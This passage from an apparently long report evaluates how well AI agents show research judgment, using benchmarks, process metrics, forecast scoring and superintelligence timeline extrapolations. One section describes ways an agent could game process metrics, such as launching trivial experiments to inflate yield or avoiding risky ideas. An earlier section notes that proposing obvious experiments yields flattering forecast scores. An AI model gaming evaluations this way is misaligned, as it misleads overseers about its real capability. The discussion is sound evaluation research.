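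The simulation relates taste to general capability, which Jaffe and Sherburn measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on that index, whereas Kokotajlo's August settings implied a doubling about every 8 points. Changing the setting to 4.6 points raises the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from about mid-2030 to late 2028.

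Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes a trend less than a year old will continue, although the earlier trend was one doubling every 15.7 points. It also assumes progress on small, easily checked tasks carries over to the much larger experiments at leading laboratories.

Another assumption is that the parts of research judgment TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the part it does. Jaffe and Sherburn say that if these parts improve more slowly, the forecasting results are upper bounds.

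A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $E$ be skill at experiments, $P$ skill at choosing problems, and $w$ the weight of experiments in overall research taste:

$$T = E^{\,w} P^{\,1-w}$$

If $P$ doesn't improve at all, $T$ doubles every $4.6/w$ points. With equal weights, that is every 9.2 points, slower than the 8 points Kokotajlo had already assumed, so the TasteVal trend would be a reason to move the date for superintelligence later. Nobody knows the right weights, and $P$ has probably improved at least somewhat, but whether the date should move earlier or later depends on a skill that the benchmark leaves out.

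The dates are already outdated. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is making progress, though one of the forecasters' supporting methods extrapolates research taste as a single quantity.

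They also ran the AI Futures Model again, keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In the median case, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. On TasteVal, Opus 5.0 had matched the best of the recruited experts by August. Some of the gap between these two results could come from different comparison groups, or from errors in the simulation. A gap would also appear if models are much better at running experiments on a given problem than at the rest of research.

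## Behaviour recorded during research runs

A final score can't show whether an agent planned well or got lucky, but the log of its run holds every command, result and note. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a public collection of such logs, argues for studying them for this reason. Turning a log into evidence about research judgment takes several steps, and each can go wrong.

### From a log to a count

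A process metric needs an event, a way to detect it, a rule for counting it, and an argument that a higher or lower count reflects better judgment. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) built such metrics for 119 existing runs in which agents trained small language models, designed chips or tried to break a training-speed record.

One metric is experiment yield, the share of launched experiments whose results the agent read and judged, for instance as better or worse than before, without later withdrawing the verdict. A language model reads the log five steps at a time to find these verdicts. It must quote the log for each one, and a program discards quotations that don't match. In one run, the agent launched 62 experiments and judged 30, a yield of 0.48.

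Detecting a behaviour depends on what the log contains. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.08 on the scale that includes experiment yield, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.5, but models whose logs omit their reasoning score low on this scale regardless of what that reasoning was.

The argument about direction can also fail. Reading results is good practice, but an agent can misread every result and still have a perfect yield. In runs where the true results were available, only 16% of the improvements that agents claimed in the speed contest, and 29% in chip design, actually beat the run's best result so far. In the speed contest, 60% of follow-up experiments built on a claimed improvement that wasn't real.

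### Abandoning an idea early

Suppose the agent with the web text tries a filter, sees no improvement, and drops the idea after one run. Whether this is good judgment depends on how informative the run was. Say the agent gave the filter a 40% chance of working, and the test shows a false improvement 5% of the time. If the test would detect a working filter 90% of the time, the chance that the filter works after a failed test is

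$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.1}{0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.95} \approx 7\%$$

If the test would detect a working filter only 20% of the time, the chance is still

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.95} \approx 36\%$$

Dropping the filter is sensible in the first case but premature in the second, where the agent has learned almost nothing. A count of abandoned ideas doesn't distinguish between the two decisions.

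Real agents sometimes persist with an idea for too long and sometimes give up too early. In the chip-design runs, the fourth and later tries of an idea took up 36% of experiments but produced 10% of the real gain, so the agents would probably have done better to move on sooner. On hypothesis-driven tasks in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), agents revised their beliefs after contrary evidence in only 26% of runs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to have much chance of detecting success.

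Shi and colleagues treat switching and persisting as legitimate styles and award no points for either. A metric of judgment would have to record how strong the evidence was when the agent switched, which is much harder to detect than the switch itself.

### Measuring a material with a faulty simulator

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) compares agents' behaviour with exactly known answers. The agent receives data from one experiment on a plate of unknown material, heated at the front and cooling in air at the back. It also gets a heat-flow simulator, a limited computing budget, and four more experiments to design. The agent must report the plate's conductivity, its heat capacity and how fast it loses heat at the back, giving for each a range that the agent is 95% sure contains the true value.

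The "real" plate is a more detailed simulation, so the true values are known. In 38 of the 93 test tasks, the plate has a physical effect that the agent's simulator lacks: a glued joint, radiation from the front, heat loss through the sides, or conductivity that changes with temperature. In one example with a hidden joint, the simulator's best fit looks nearly perfect, but its conductivity is 12% too low. Other tasks have uninformative data, a simulator set too coarsely, or several simulators to choose from. Nothing is wrong in about 30% of tasks, so an agent can't succeed by distrusting everything.

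The score for a range from $l$ to $u$ with true value $y$, all on a $\log_{10}$ scale, is

$$S = (u-l) + 40\max(l-y,\,0) + 40\max(y-u,\,0)$$

Lower scores are better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, a wide range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, and a narrow but wrong range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66. An agent does best by reporting the range it is actually 95% sure contains the true value.

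Nine models attempted each task three times, for 2,511 episodes. The current Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored at or near the maximum when the data were weak, the simulator was too coarse, or the right simulator was available. The table covers the 38 tasks with missing physics, when each model used its default reasoning setting.

| Model | Score (lower is better) | Ranges containing the truth | Named the hidden effect | Ran a low-power experiment | Based its answer on one dataset |
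|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.020 | 99% | 89% | 50% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.037 | 94% | 66% | 70% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.75 | 56% | 25% | 42% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.77 | 62% | 35% | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.35 | 49% | 14% | 7% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.39 | 39% | 3% | 17% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.43 | 38% | 14% | 31% | 28% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 1.76 | 20% | 0% | 28% | 1% |
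| Gemma 4 31B | 2.07 | 22% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Across the nine models, naming the hidden effect tracks the main score closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Within episodes the link is looser. When Opus 5.5 named the effect, its ranges contained the truth 77% of the time, compared with 100% for Astra. When Astra didn't name it, the figure was still 82%. From the averages, the matching figure for Opus 5.5 must be about 54%. If Opus 5.5 had named the effect as often as Astra but kept its own accuracy in each case, its coverage would have been

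$$0.66 \times 0.77 + 0.34 \times 0.54 \approx 69\%$$

That closes only 7 points of the 32-point gap between the two models. Most of the difference comes from how they measured. Astra often heated the plate gently, so temperature-dependent effects almost vanished, and it based its answer on data that the simulator fitted well. It named side heat loss in only 1 of 33 episodes, yet 85% of its ranges on those tasks contained the true value.

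Models that are better on average at explaining a misfit therefore also tend to be better at designing a measurement that avoids it, but the two do not reliably occur together in individual episodes. This is some evidence that interpreting results and designing experiments are different skills, even if better models tend to have more of both.

Counting the useful behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because the count includes experiments that the agent ran and then failed to use. Sonnet 5.5 ran a low-power experiment in 48 of its 114 episodes, but in 37 of those 48 it based its final answer on data that the simulator fitted badly.

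### Counting words instead of diagnoses

To decide whether an agent had named the effect, Weston and colleagues first searched its conclusions for keywords. They later replaced the search with two language models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which read each conclusion without being told who wrote it. A diagnosis counted only if both models accepted it.

The keyword search found 90% of the diagnoses the judges identified (recall), but only 64% of the conclusions it flagged contained one (precision). Its total was therefore 0.90/0.64 ≈ 1.4 times the judges' total.

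Dividing every model's count by 1.4 wouldn't fix this, because the error differs so much between models. The search credited Haiku 5.5 with naming the effect in 53% of episodes, while the judges accepted 14%. For Muse Glimmer the figures were 33% and 0%. At default settings the search overstated success for every model except Astra, which it credited with 58% when the judges accepted 66%. The gap between Astra and Haiku 5.5 was thus 5 points by keywords and 52 points by the judges' reading. (Haiku 5.5 at maximum reasoning was also slightly understated, at 64% against 67%.)

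The search counted mentions of the effect, so a conclusion could get credit without identifying it as the cause. The judges agreed with each other on 98% of conclusions, but nobody has compared their judgments with those of human readers, and the judges could be making the same mistakes.

### Expert habits that a strong model lacks

In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best-performing human experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied from run to run. They later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. The experts typically made one change per experiment, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment. It rarely abandoned an idea partway, and when it did, the reason was usually a bug.

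Fable 5.1 still had a compute multiplier of 1.72, so a model with weaker habits can score well. Better knowledge of methods may have made up for its weaker habits, or the habits may matter less on these tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to have little scoring noise, which makes repeats less valuable, but training still adds noise.

Bundling also makes counts harder to compare. If Fable 5.1 tests five filters in one experiment and an expert tests them in five, the expert has five chances to abandon an experiment and the model has one. Their abandonment rates aren't comparable unless someone first splits the bundles into separate runs.

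A model with better habits can also get worse results. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), the model that ranked sixth of seven on results scored highest on one of three process measures, though only narrowly (0.928, against 0.920 for the model with the best results).

### Two projects graded by the original authors

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to review the agents' work as conference submissions. One question was about controlling the personality traits of language models by changing their weights. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data becomes unreliable on new data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and credits for GPU time.

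The researchers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They were impressed by the literature reviews and found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The engineering also worked. But the agents tested their ideas on hand-picked or artificial data and drew conclusions the tests couldn't support. After a few signals inside the tabular model had failed, one agent concluded that no such signal could help, which the reviewer called a kind of "proof by example".

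According to the logs, the tabular agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never revised its approach again, though it had about 110 hours left. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

The agents' own automatic reviewing system raised many of the same objections and rejected every draft over fifteen rounds. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They would have scored highly on a metric that counted responses to criticism.

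How much of its budget an agent uses is no better a guide. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole budget in just over two days, but it too ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new.

There were only a handful of runs, and newer models have since overtaken the ones used. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the questions. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call the failures poor judgment, a lack of creativity, or attachment to an early belief. The logs are better evidence of what the agents did than of which label is right.

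### Whether process metrics predict results

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison. It correlates twelve process metrics with final results in 324 runs on 18 machine-learning tasks. Six agent designs used the same model, GPT-5.4, so the study compares search strategies, not models.

The final result correlated most strongly (0.78) with the average of the best result so far over a run, which overlaps with the final result by definition. Agents that beat the baseline sooner also tended to finish higher (a correlation of −0.29 with the step of first improvement). The correlations with how far an agent moved from the starting code (0.12) and how many directions it searched (−0.14) would not pass a significance threshold adjusted for testing twelve metrics. The other eight correlations weren't significant even without the adjustment.

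The link between early improvement and final results may be weak evidence about judgment, because Zou and colleagues pooled all the tasks. On an easy task, most agents improve early and finish far above the baseline, while on a hard one they improve late and only slightly. This difference between tasks would produce a correlation even if all the agents were equally good. Comparing runs within each task would avoid the problem.

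Findings conflict on whether more diverse ideas go with better results. An earlier paper on the same benchmark, *FML-bench* (2025), linked greater diversity to better results on five tasks, and *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a similar finding from a set of data-science competitions. In the 18-task study, however, the correlation between results and the number of distinct kinds of solution was 0.01.

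One reason may be that the right amount of exploration depends on the task. An agent that kept only changes that helped immediately ranked first on tasks where improvements were common, but sixth where they were rare. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts this way and explores more broadly once progress stalls. Its average improvement was 0.208, compared with 0.193 for the best of the original six agents. This is experimental evidence, not just a correlation, but the gain is small and was measured on the same tasks that they used to devise the rule.

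The most promising predictor, from Shi and colleagues, is the number of new ideas first tested in the second half of a run. They ranked runs within each task, which avoids the pooling problem, and found a correlation of 0.53 between this number and outcome. The correlation was positive on all three benchmarks. But they chose this predictor as the strongest of several statistics, and better models might both score higher and test more late ideas. When the same model attempted a task twice, the higher-scoring run tested more late ideas in 11 of 16 pairs. Chance alone would produce 11 or more about 10% of the time.

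A useful process metric must also add to what the evaluator already knows. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, tested this on 1,255 runs in which agents wrote software tests, a narrower job than research. They predicted whether each test would correctly identify a bug and its fix in code repositories left out of the fitting. Adding the largest of five judge models' ratings of the run to the visible outcome and cost raised the chance of ranking a good test above a bad one by 5 percentage points. The gains from the four smaller judges' ratings were not distinguishable from zero. When the prediction also used eight simple measures of behaviour, such as the number of searches, the largest judge's ratings added only 2 points.

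That judge's ratings, used on their own, were 10 points more accurate when it was told the visible outcome. An evaluator assessing the process should therefore hide the outcome from the judge; otherwise the ratings will partly reflect the outcome.

Weston and colleagues came closest to testing a cause by telling three Claude models to find conditions in which the simulator was accurate and base their answers on data from those conditions, as Astra had done. On new tasks, the share of episodes in which Opus 5.5 ran a low-power experiment rose from 6% to 93%. Its typical error fell from 13% to 6%, and its score became 2.2 times better. But the share of its ranges that contained the true value rose by only 1 percentage point, because the ranges narrowed as the errors fell.

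The strategy evidently helped, but the instruction changed several behaviours at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The gain was also much smaller than the comparison with Astra might have suggested. Telling the models just to widen their ranges did not change their scores or coverage.

### Training on a process metric

The same experiment suggests what could happen if developers trained agents to score well on a process metric. With the instruction, Sonnet 5.5 ran low-power experiments in 99% of episodes, more often than Astra did without the instruction, but its coverage didn't change. Ranking the two models by how often they ran these experiments would now put Sonnet 5.5 first. Running them had been a sign of good measurement because Astra also made other good decisions, and a model can learn to run them without learning to make those decisions.

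Training would also favour the easiest version of whatever the metric counts. An agent rewarded for repeating experiments could rerun a one-minute test on a tiny dataset, which reveals little about the noise in a ten-hour run.

Shi and colleagues designed their metrics to resist gaming. They list five ways to game them, including stating many trivial hypotheses and admitting errors without changing anything. Their main defence is to give credit only when the agent carries out a relevant action, not for writing alone. But relevant actions can also be trivial. An agent could raise its experiment yield by launching many experiments with obvious results and judging each one correctly. It could also test only safe ideas to avoid being scored on how it handles contradicted ones, because that metric is not scored when there are fewer than five contradictions.

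Nobody yet knows how well these defences work, since the agents in the 119 runs did not know about the metrics. Yan and colleagues note that rewarding good steps can still be useful in training. To find out whether this training has improved an agent's research, a developer would need final results on new tasks and process metrics that were not used in the training.

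## Advance judgments compared with executed experiments

Researchers can test a judgment about an experiment by recording it before the experiment runs and comparing it with the result. Doing this properly takes a lot of resources, because they have to carry out every idea, including the ones that look bad.

### Ideas rated before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested ideas for new ways of prompting language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from human researchers and from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had preferred the agent's. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea. People had written 19 of the ideas and the agent 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each, and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't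 know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the resulting code and short papers.

| Average rating (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored 0.79 points higher overall than the human ideas before execution and 0.56 points lower afterwards. Their ratings fell significantly more than those of the human ideas (p = 0.004 for the overall rating), but none of the differences after execution is significant when each idea counts once. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but leaves open whether the human ideas were better.

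Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and rated the idea as if the experiments would succeed. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high costs. In six of the AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those six barely changes the findings.

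The ratings given before execution were also poor predictors of which ideas would turn out well. The correlation between overall ratings before and after execution was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. The largest correlation in either direction was −0.32, for excitement about the AI ideas. With so few ideas, a correlation must exceed about 0.4 to be distinguishable from zero, and noise in both sets of ratings would hide a modest relationship. Still, the results are discouraging for using ratings of proposals to measure research judgment. The study can't show whether a person who rates proposals well also foresees results well, because it compares average ratings rather than individual raters.

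### Picking the winner of two ideas

A forecast, unlike a rating, has a definite right answer. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of methods from published papers, removed the results, and asked language models which method had won on more benchmarks. At least one method in every test pair came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of pairs when it could search the literature. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, it reached 77% on the 1,585 test pairs.

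Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 harder pairs. The experts spent nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). The seven-pair gap is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Picking the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 60.0%, but identifying those experts requires knowing the correct answers.

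A further test used unpublished results from projects in the execution study by Si and colleagues. The system correctly judged whether the new idea had beaten its baseline in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models at a similar task. This is some reason to treat predicting which idea will work better as a separate skill, since training a small model to do this does not by itself teach it to plan a research project.

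### From seven papers to 415 experiments

In rTaste, Kanke had the same agents propose experiments, forecast their results and rank them. Six models each received seven papers on language processing, all released in August or September 2026 so there was little follow-up work to copy. Each model worked on each paper once alone and once as a team of copies. One of the 84 attempts failed when the provider refused the requests. The other 83 each produced five experiments, 415 in total.

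An attempt went through these steps:

1. The agent read the paper and its code, searched the literature, and committed to five small experiments. For each, it wrote down a hypothesis, a method and an event, meaning that one stated number would pass a stated threshold.
2. It gave the probability of each event and ranked the five experiments by how worth pursuing they were. It knew that all five would run, so a poor ranking cost nothing.
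3. A separate model, either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, implemented each experiment on one GPU within 45 minutes, without seeing the forecasts or the ranking.
4. The finished program ran again on a fresh machine, and the new result decided whether the event had occurred. This worked for 412 of the 415 experiments.
5. Three models audited the results. Two of the same models had also searched for earlier work before the run, to decide whether the experiment was new.

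The auditors called an experiment sound if it followed the agent's plan and produced valid evidence. They also rated its research value from 0 to 3. Of the 415 experiments, 194 (47%) were sound, new and rated 2 or 3 for value.

Most of the 194 experiments were fairly predictable next steps. Kanke had three models review each experiment alongside the original paper. Only 73 experiments went beyond the paper with an idea that at least two of the models thought few or no researchers would list among their first ten follow-ups. The agents also had many of the same ideas. One paper described a faster way to generate text and argued in an appendix that the method was correct. All eight attempts by the four larger models on this paper began with the same check of that argument.

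### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If an agent gives a web-text filter an 80% chance of lowering the error by a stated amount, the forecast scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ when the filter does so and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ when it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and an agent that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

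The agents' forecasts scored 0.192 on average, where lower is better. Forecasting every experiment at the event rate from the other six papers would have scored 0.240, so the agents had some ability to predict the results. But a fresh copy of each model, which saw only the paper and the five written plans, scored 0.198. The agents' 0.006 advantage could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse).

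The agents' searching and code reading therefore gave them no measurable advantage in forecasting. They may have learned little that helped them forecast. Another possible explanation, which Kanke acknowledges, is that the fresh copy already had most of the useful information, because each plan had to be complete enough for a separate model to implement.

Comparing models by their forecasts of their own experiments would be a mistake. If an event has probability $p$ and the forecaster knows $p$, the expected Brier score is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95 and 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. An agent could therefore get an excellent (low) score by proposing experiments with obvious results, which are usually the least worth running.

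The agents also chose their own thresholds. Four attempts at one paper tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size, and the reviewers read all four results as support. But the event occurred only for the three agents that had required a gap of 5 percentage points; the fourth had required 8. GPT-6 Astra often set strict thresholds, and only 20% of its events occurred. It scored 0.120, better than the 0.16 it would have scored by predicting 20% every time. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.251, worse than the score of about 0.21 it would have received by always predicting 29%, its actual event rate.

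### Where the models' orders differ

Kanke had all six models forecast the results of every experiment from its written plan, which makes the comparison fairer. The table combines each model's solo and team attempts.

| Model | Sound, valuable and new | Beyond the paper and not obvious | Brier score on everyone's experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 67% | 60% | 0.182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 15% | 0.181 |
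| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 60% | 0.179 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53% | 10% | 0.192 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27% | 19% | 0.216 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 11% | 17% | 0.205 |

The four larger models proposed better experiments and forecast more accurately than Luna and Muse Spark. General capability could easily explain this. Among the larger models, the ranking by proposal quality changes from paper to paper and the Brier scores are close, so small differences in those two columns mean little.

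The differences in the column for non-obvious experiments are harder to explain by general capability. On all seven papers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed such experiments far more often than the two large Claude models did, with an average gap of 48 percentage points (95% confidence interval 29 to 66). Opus 5.5 forecast results about as well as Astra and proposed slightly more experiments that were sound, valuable and new, but its ideas were much more predictable.

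This could reflect a difference in priorities rather than ability. About half of Opus 5.5's experiments checked a claim in the original paper, which is useful work even if many researchers would think of it. The reviewing models recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the Claude models' experiments than for those of Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. A test would be to ask every model explicitly for experiments that few researchers would think of. If Opus 5.5 then caught up, the gap in the table would mostly reflect its choice of experiments.

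Luna's experiments were sound as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but only 38% of Luna's sound experiments gave informative evidence about the hypothesis, compared with 74% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Choosing the best of five

The agents' top choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of attempts, compared with 20% for a random pick. But always picking the experiment the agent wrote first works about as well. The agents' top choice did better by only 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15), and in 47% of attempts it was the experiment they had written first.

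This doesn't necessarily mean the agents chose badly, since an agent that thinks of its best idea first has already done some choosing by the time it writes the list. But the experiments written first were also the most obvious, and 61% of them appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that the models had written from the paper alone, compared with 35% of those written fifth.

A preference for likely successes could also produce the 38%. The event occurred for 47% of first choices and 29% of last choices. The auditors, who had seen the results, ranked sound experiments higher when the event had occurred, mostly because the evidence was clearer. An agent that ranked its experiments only by their chance of success might therefore agree with the auditors fairly often without knowing which question mattered more. The first choices were also sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick,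 which counts against the rankings.

An agent might rank experiments more carefully if its ranking decided which ones were run. Kanke suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own experiments, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison.

### How far to trust the labels

Models supplied all the quality labels in rTaste, and two of the three auditors, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were also among the models tested. The auditors agreed moderately on research value, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.69 between pairs (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed poorly on whether an experiment had followed its plan, with a kappa of 0.09 to 0.32. They also disagreed on novelty. Opus 5.5 called 387 of the 415 experiments distinct from earlier work, while GPT-6.1 Sol called 298 distinct.

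In one check, another model inserted a defect into copies of ten experiments. The auditors flagged eight of the copies and none of the originals, so they can catch many faulty experiments. The check did not test whether they can recognise a valuable one. The forecasting results depend less on the auditors' labels, because the rerun produces a number that is compared with a threshold the agent has already set.

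No human researchers did the same tasks, so it is unclear whether a Brier score of 0.192 or a 38% match is good. The models also tried each task only once, so nobody knows how much the results would change if they tried again.

### Predicting the size of a change

An agent choosing between a small, sure gain and a large, doubtful one needs to predict both whether a change will help and how much. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed and implemented changes to working solutions for eight past data-science competitions. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the current code and score, and the proposed change. The table covers 269 changes. Variance explained ($R^2$) measures how closely the predicted and actual score changes follow a straight line.

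| Model | Variance explained ($R^2$) | Direction predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

Under a simple statistical model, an agent that chooses the change with the highest predicted score would get a fraction $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the gain available from the best change, which is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. Agents would probably do worse in practice, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. This spread the results out, making them easier to predict than the results of several serious attempts to improve the score.

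They also conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change actually improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2. But good forecasters should show this pattern too, because the largest improvements are partly luck. Someone deciding what to run needs the opposite comparison, which starts from the prediction and asks what happened. Its slope is the $R^2$ divided by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report:

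$$\frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

When Opus 5.5 predicted that one change would beat another by one standard deviation, the actual difference averaged about 0.8 standard deviations, so by this measure its predictions were slightly too extreme. For the other four models, the actual difference averaged 0.62 to 0.72 standard deviations.

Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's $R^2$ was 0.81 on a task with tabular data and 0.02 on a leaf classification task. Each task had about 34 changes, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this gap, although a few extreme results can change $R^2$ a lot. Even within machine learning, forecasting results may depend on separate knowledge of different kinds of data.

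Jaffe and Sherburn ran a similar test on 1,173 experiments from 120 TasteVal runs. The models saw the earlier experiments in a run, with their scores, and predicted the score of another. Jaffe and Sherburn then divided each prediction's error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run. If scores had been changing by 0.04 on average, a prediction that was off by 0.02 would have a scaled error of 0.5.

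A forecast that repeats the run's last score has an average scaled error of 0.608, and one that repeats the run's best score so far has an error of 0.561. No forecaster could get below about 0.211, because the same experiment gives different scores when rerun. The true limit is probably higher, since this estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder implements a description. The best models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which puts their error near 0.41.

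This error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and one smooth curve fits the decline reasonably well. The compute multiplier from the same benchmark began to rise much faster in December 2025. If better forecasting were the main cause of that acceleration, the forecasting error might also have started to fall faster. Its smooth decline is only a hint that something else improved, because the two scales are so different.

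### Forecasting a run that has already started

A researcher watching a model train can also forecast how the run will end and stop it early. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 11 language models the first 20% of real training runs, along with each run's settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. The benchmark has 682 runs. A forecast with a skill score of 0 is no better than repeating the last value, and a score of 1 is a perfect forecast.

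The best language model scored 0.66 on smooth curves of prediction error. A curve-fitting program that used no information about the experiment scored 0.62, so most of that skill requires no understanding of research. The gap was wider on noisy reward curves from reinforcement learning, where the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter scored 0.13. No method could reliably identify the runs that would later fail, which are the ones researchers would most like to stop.

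Zhao and colleagues also trained a set of models in which a change to the code took effect only after the visible part of the run. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed in whether they included it. Picking whichever run was ahead in the visible part was right for only 46% of the pairs. This is better evidence that the two models understood what the change would do, because they couldn't have inferred its effect from the visible part of the curve.

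### Letting predictions decide what runs

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a model's judgment to decide which candidate solutions a research agent would run. The agent's average score on a set of machine-learning tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the judging model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. The gains are modest, but they show that choosing in advance can improve final results. Kanke's study couldn't test this because every experiment was run.

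The two studies also involve different kinds of choice. On a task with a fixed score, the best candidate is the one that will score highest, so choosing well depends almost entirely on forecasting well. An agent deciding which question to study also has to consider what it would learn from each possible answer, and an experiment that is almost certain to succeed may be the least useful.

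## Whether scores agree across AI models

Taste-Bench, the benchmark of decision forks, gives each model four scores. Pan and colleagues report engineering and research questions separately, and within each subject they give separate results for forks that come from parallel attempts and forks that come from detours. These scores suit Campbell and Fiske's test if the subjects count as traits and the kinds of fork as methods.

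### Four scores for each of 11 models

Three of the 14 models gave unreadable answers more than 9% of the time, so the table covers the other 11. These correlations, and the figures derived from them below, are this report's own calculations from the published scores.

| | Engineering, parallel | Research, parallel | Engineering, detour | Research, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, parallel | 1 | | | |
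| Research, parallel | 0.73 | 1 | | |
| Engineering, detour | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1 | |
| Research, detour | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 1 |

The correlation of 0.70 between the two research scores is some evidence for a research trait, but it fails Campbell and Fiske's further requirement that it be higher than the correlations between different subjects. Engineering and research correlate at 0.73 within parallel forks. Parallel engineering and detour research correlate at 0.85, although they share neither a subject nor a kind of fork. A model's parallel engineering score predicts its detour research score better than its score on the other research questions does, so at least one engineering score also reflects whatever the two research scores have in common.

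The two engineering scores agree less, with a correlation of only 0.26. Detour engineering correlates weakly with all three other scores, in large part because of Mistral Medium 3.5, which ranks last of the 11 models on those three, usually by a wide margin, but ties for fourth on detour engineering.

### Removing one model

The next table groups the six correlations by what the two scores share, with and without Mistral Medium 3.5.

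| What the two scores share | All 11 models | Average | Without Mistral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject only | 0.70 (research), 0.26 (engineering) | 0.48 | 0.36, 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Kind of fork only | 0.73 (parallel), 0.37 (detour) | 0.55 | 0.36, 0.61 | 0.49 |
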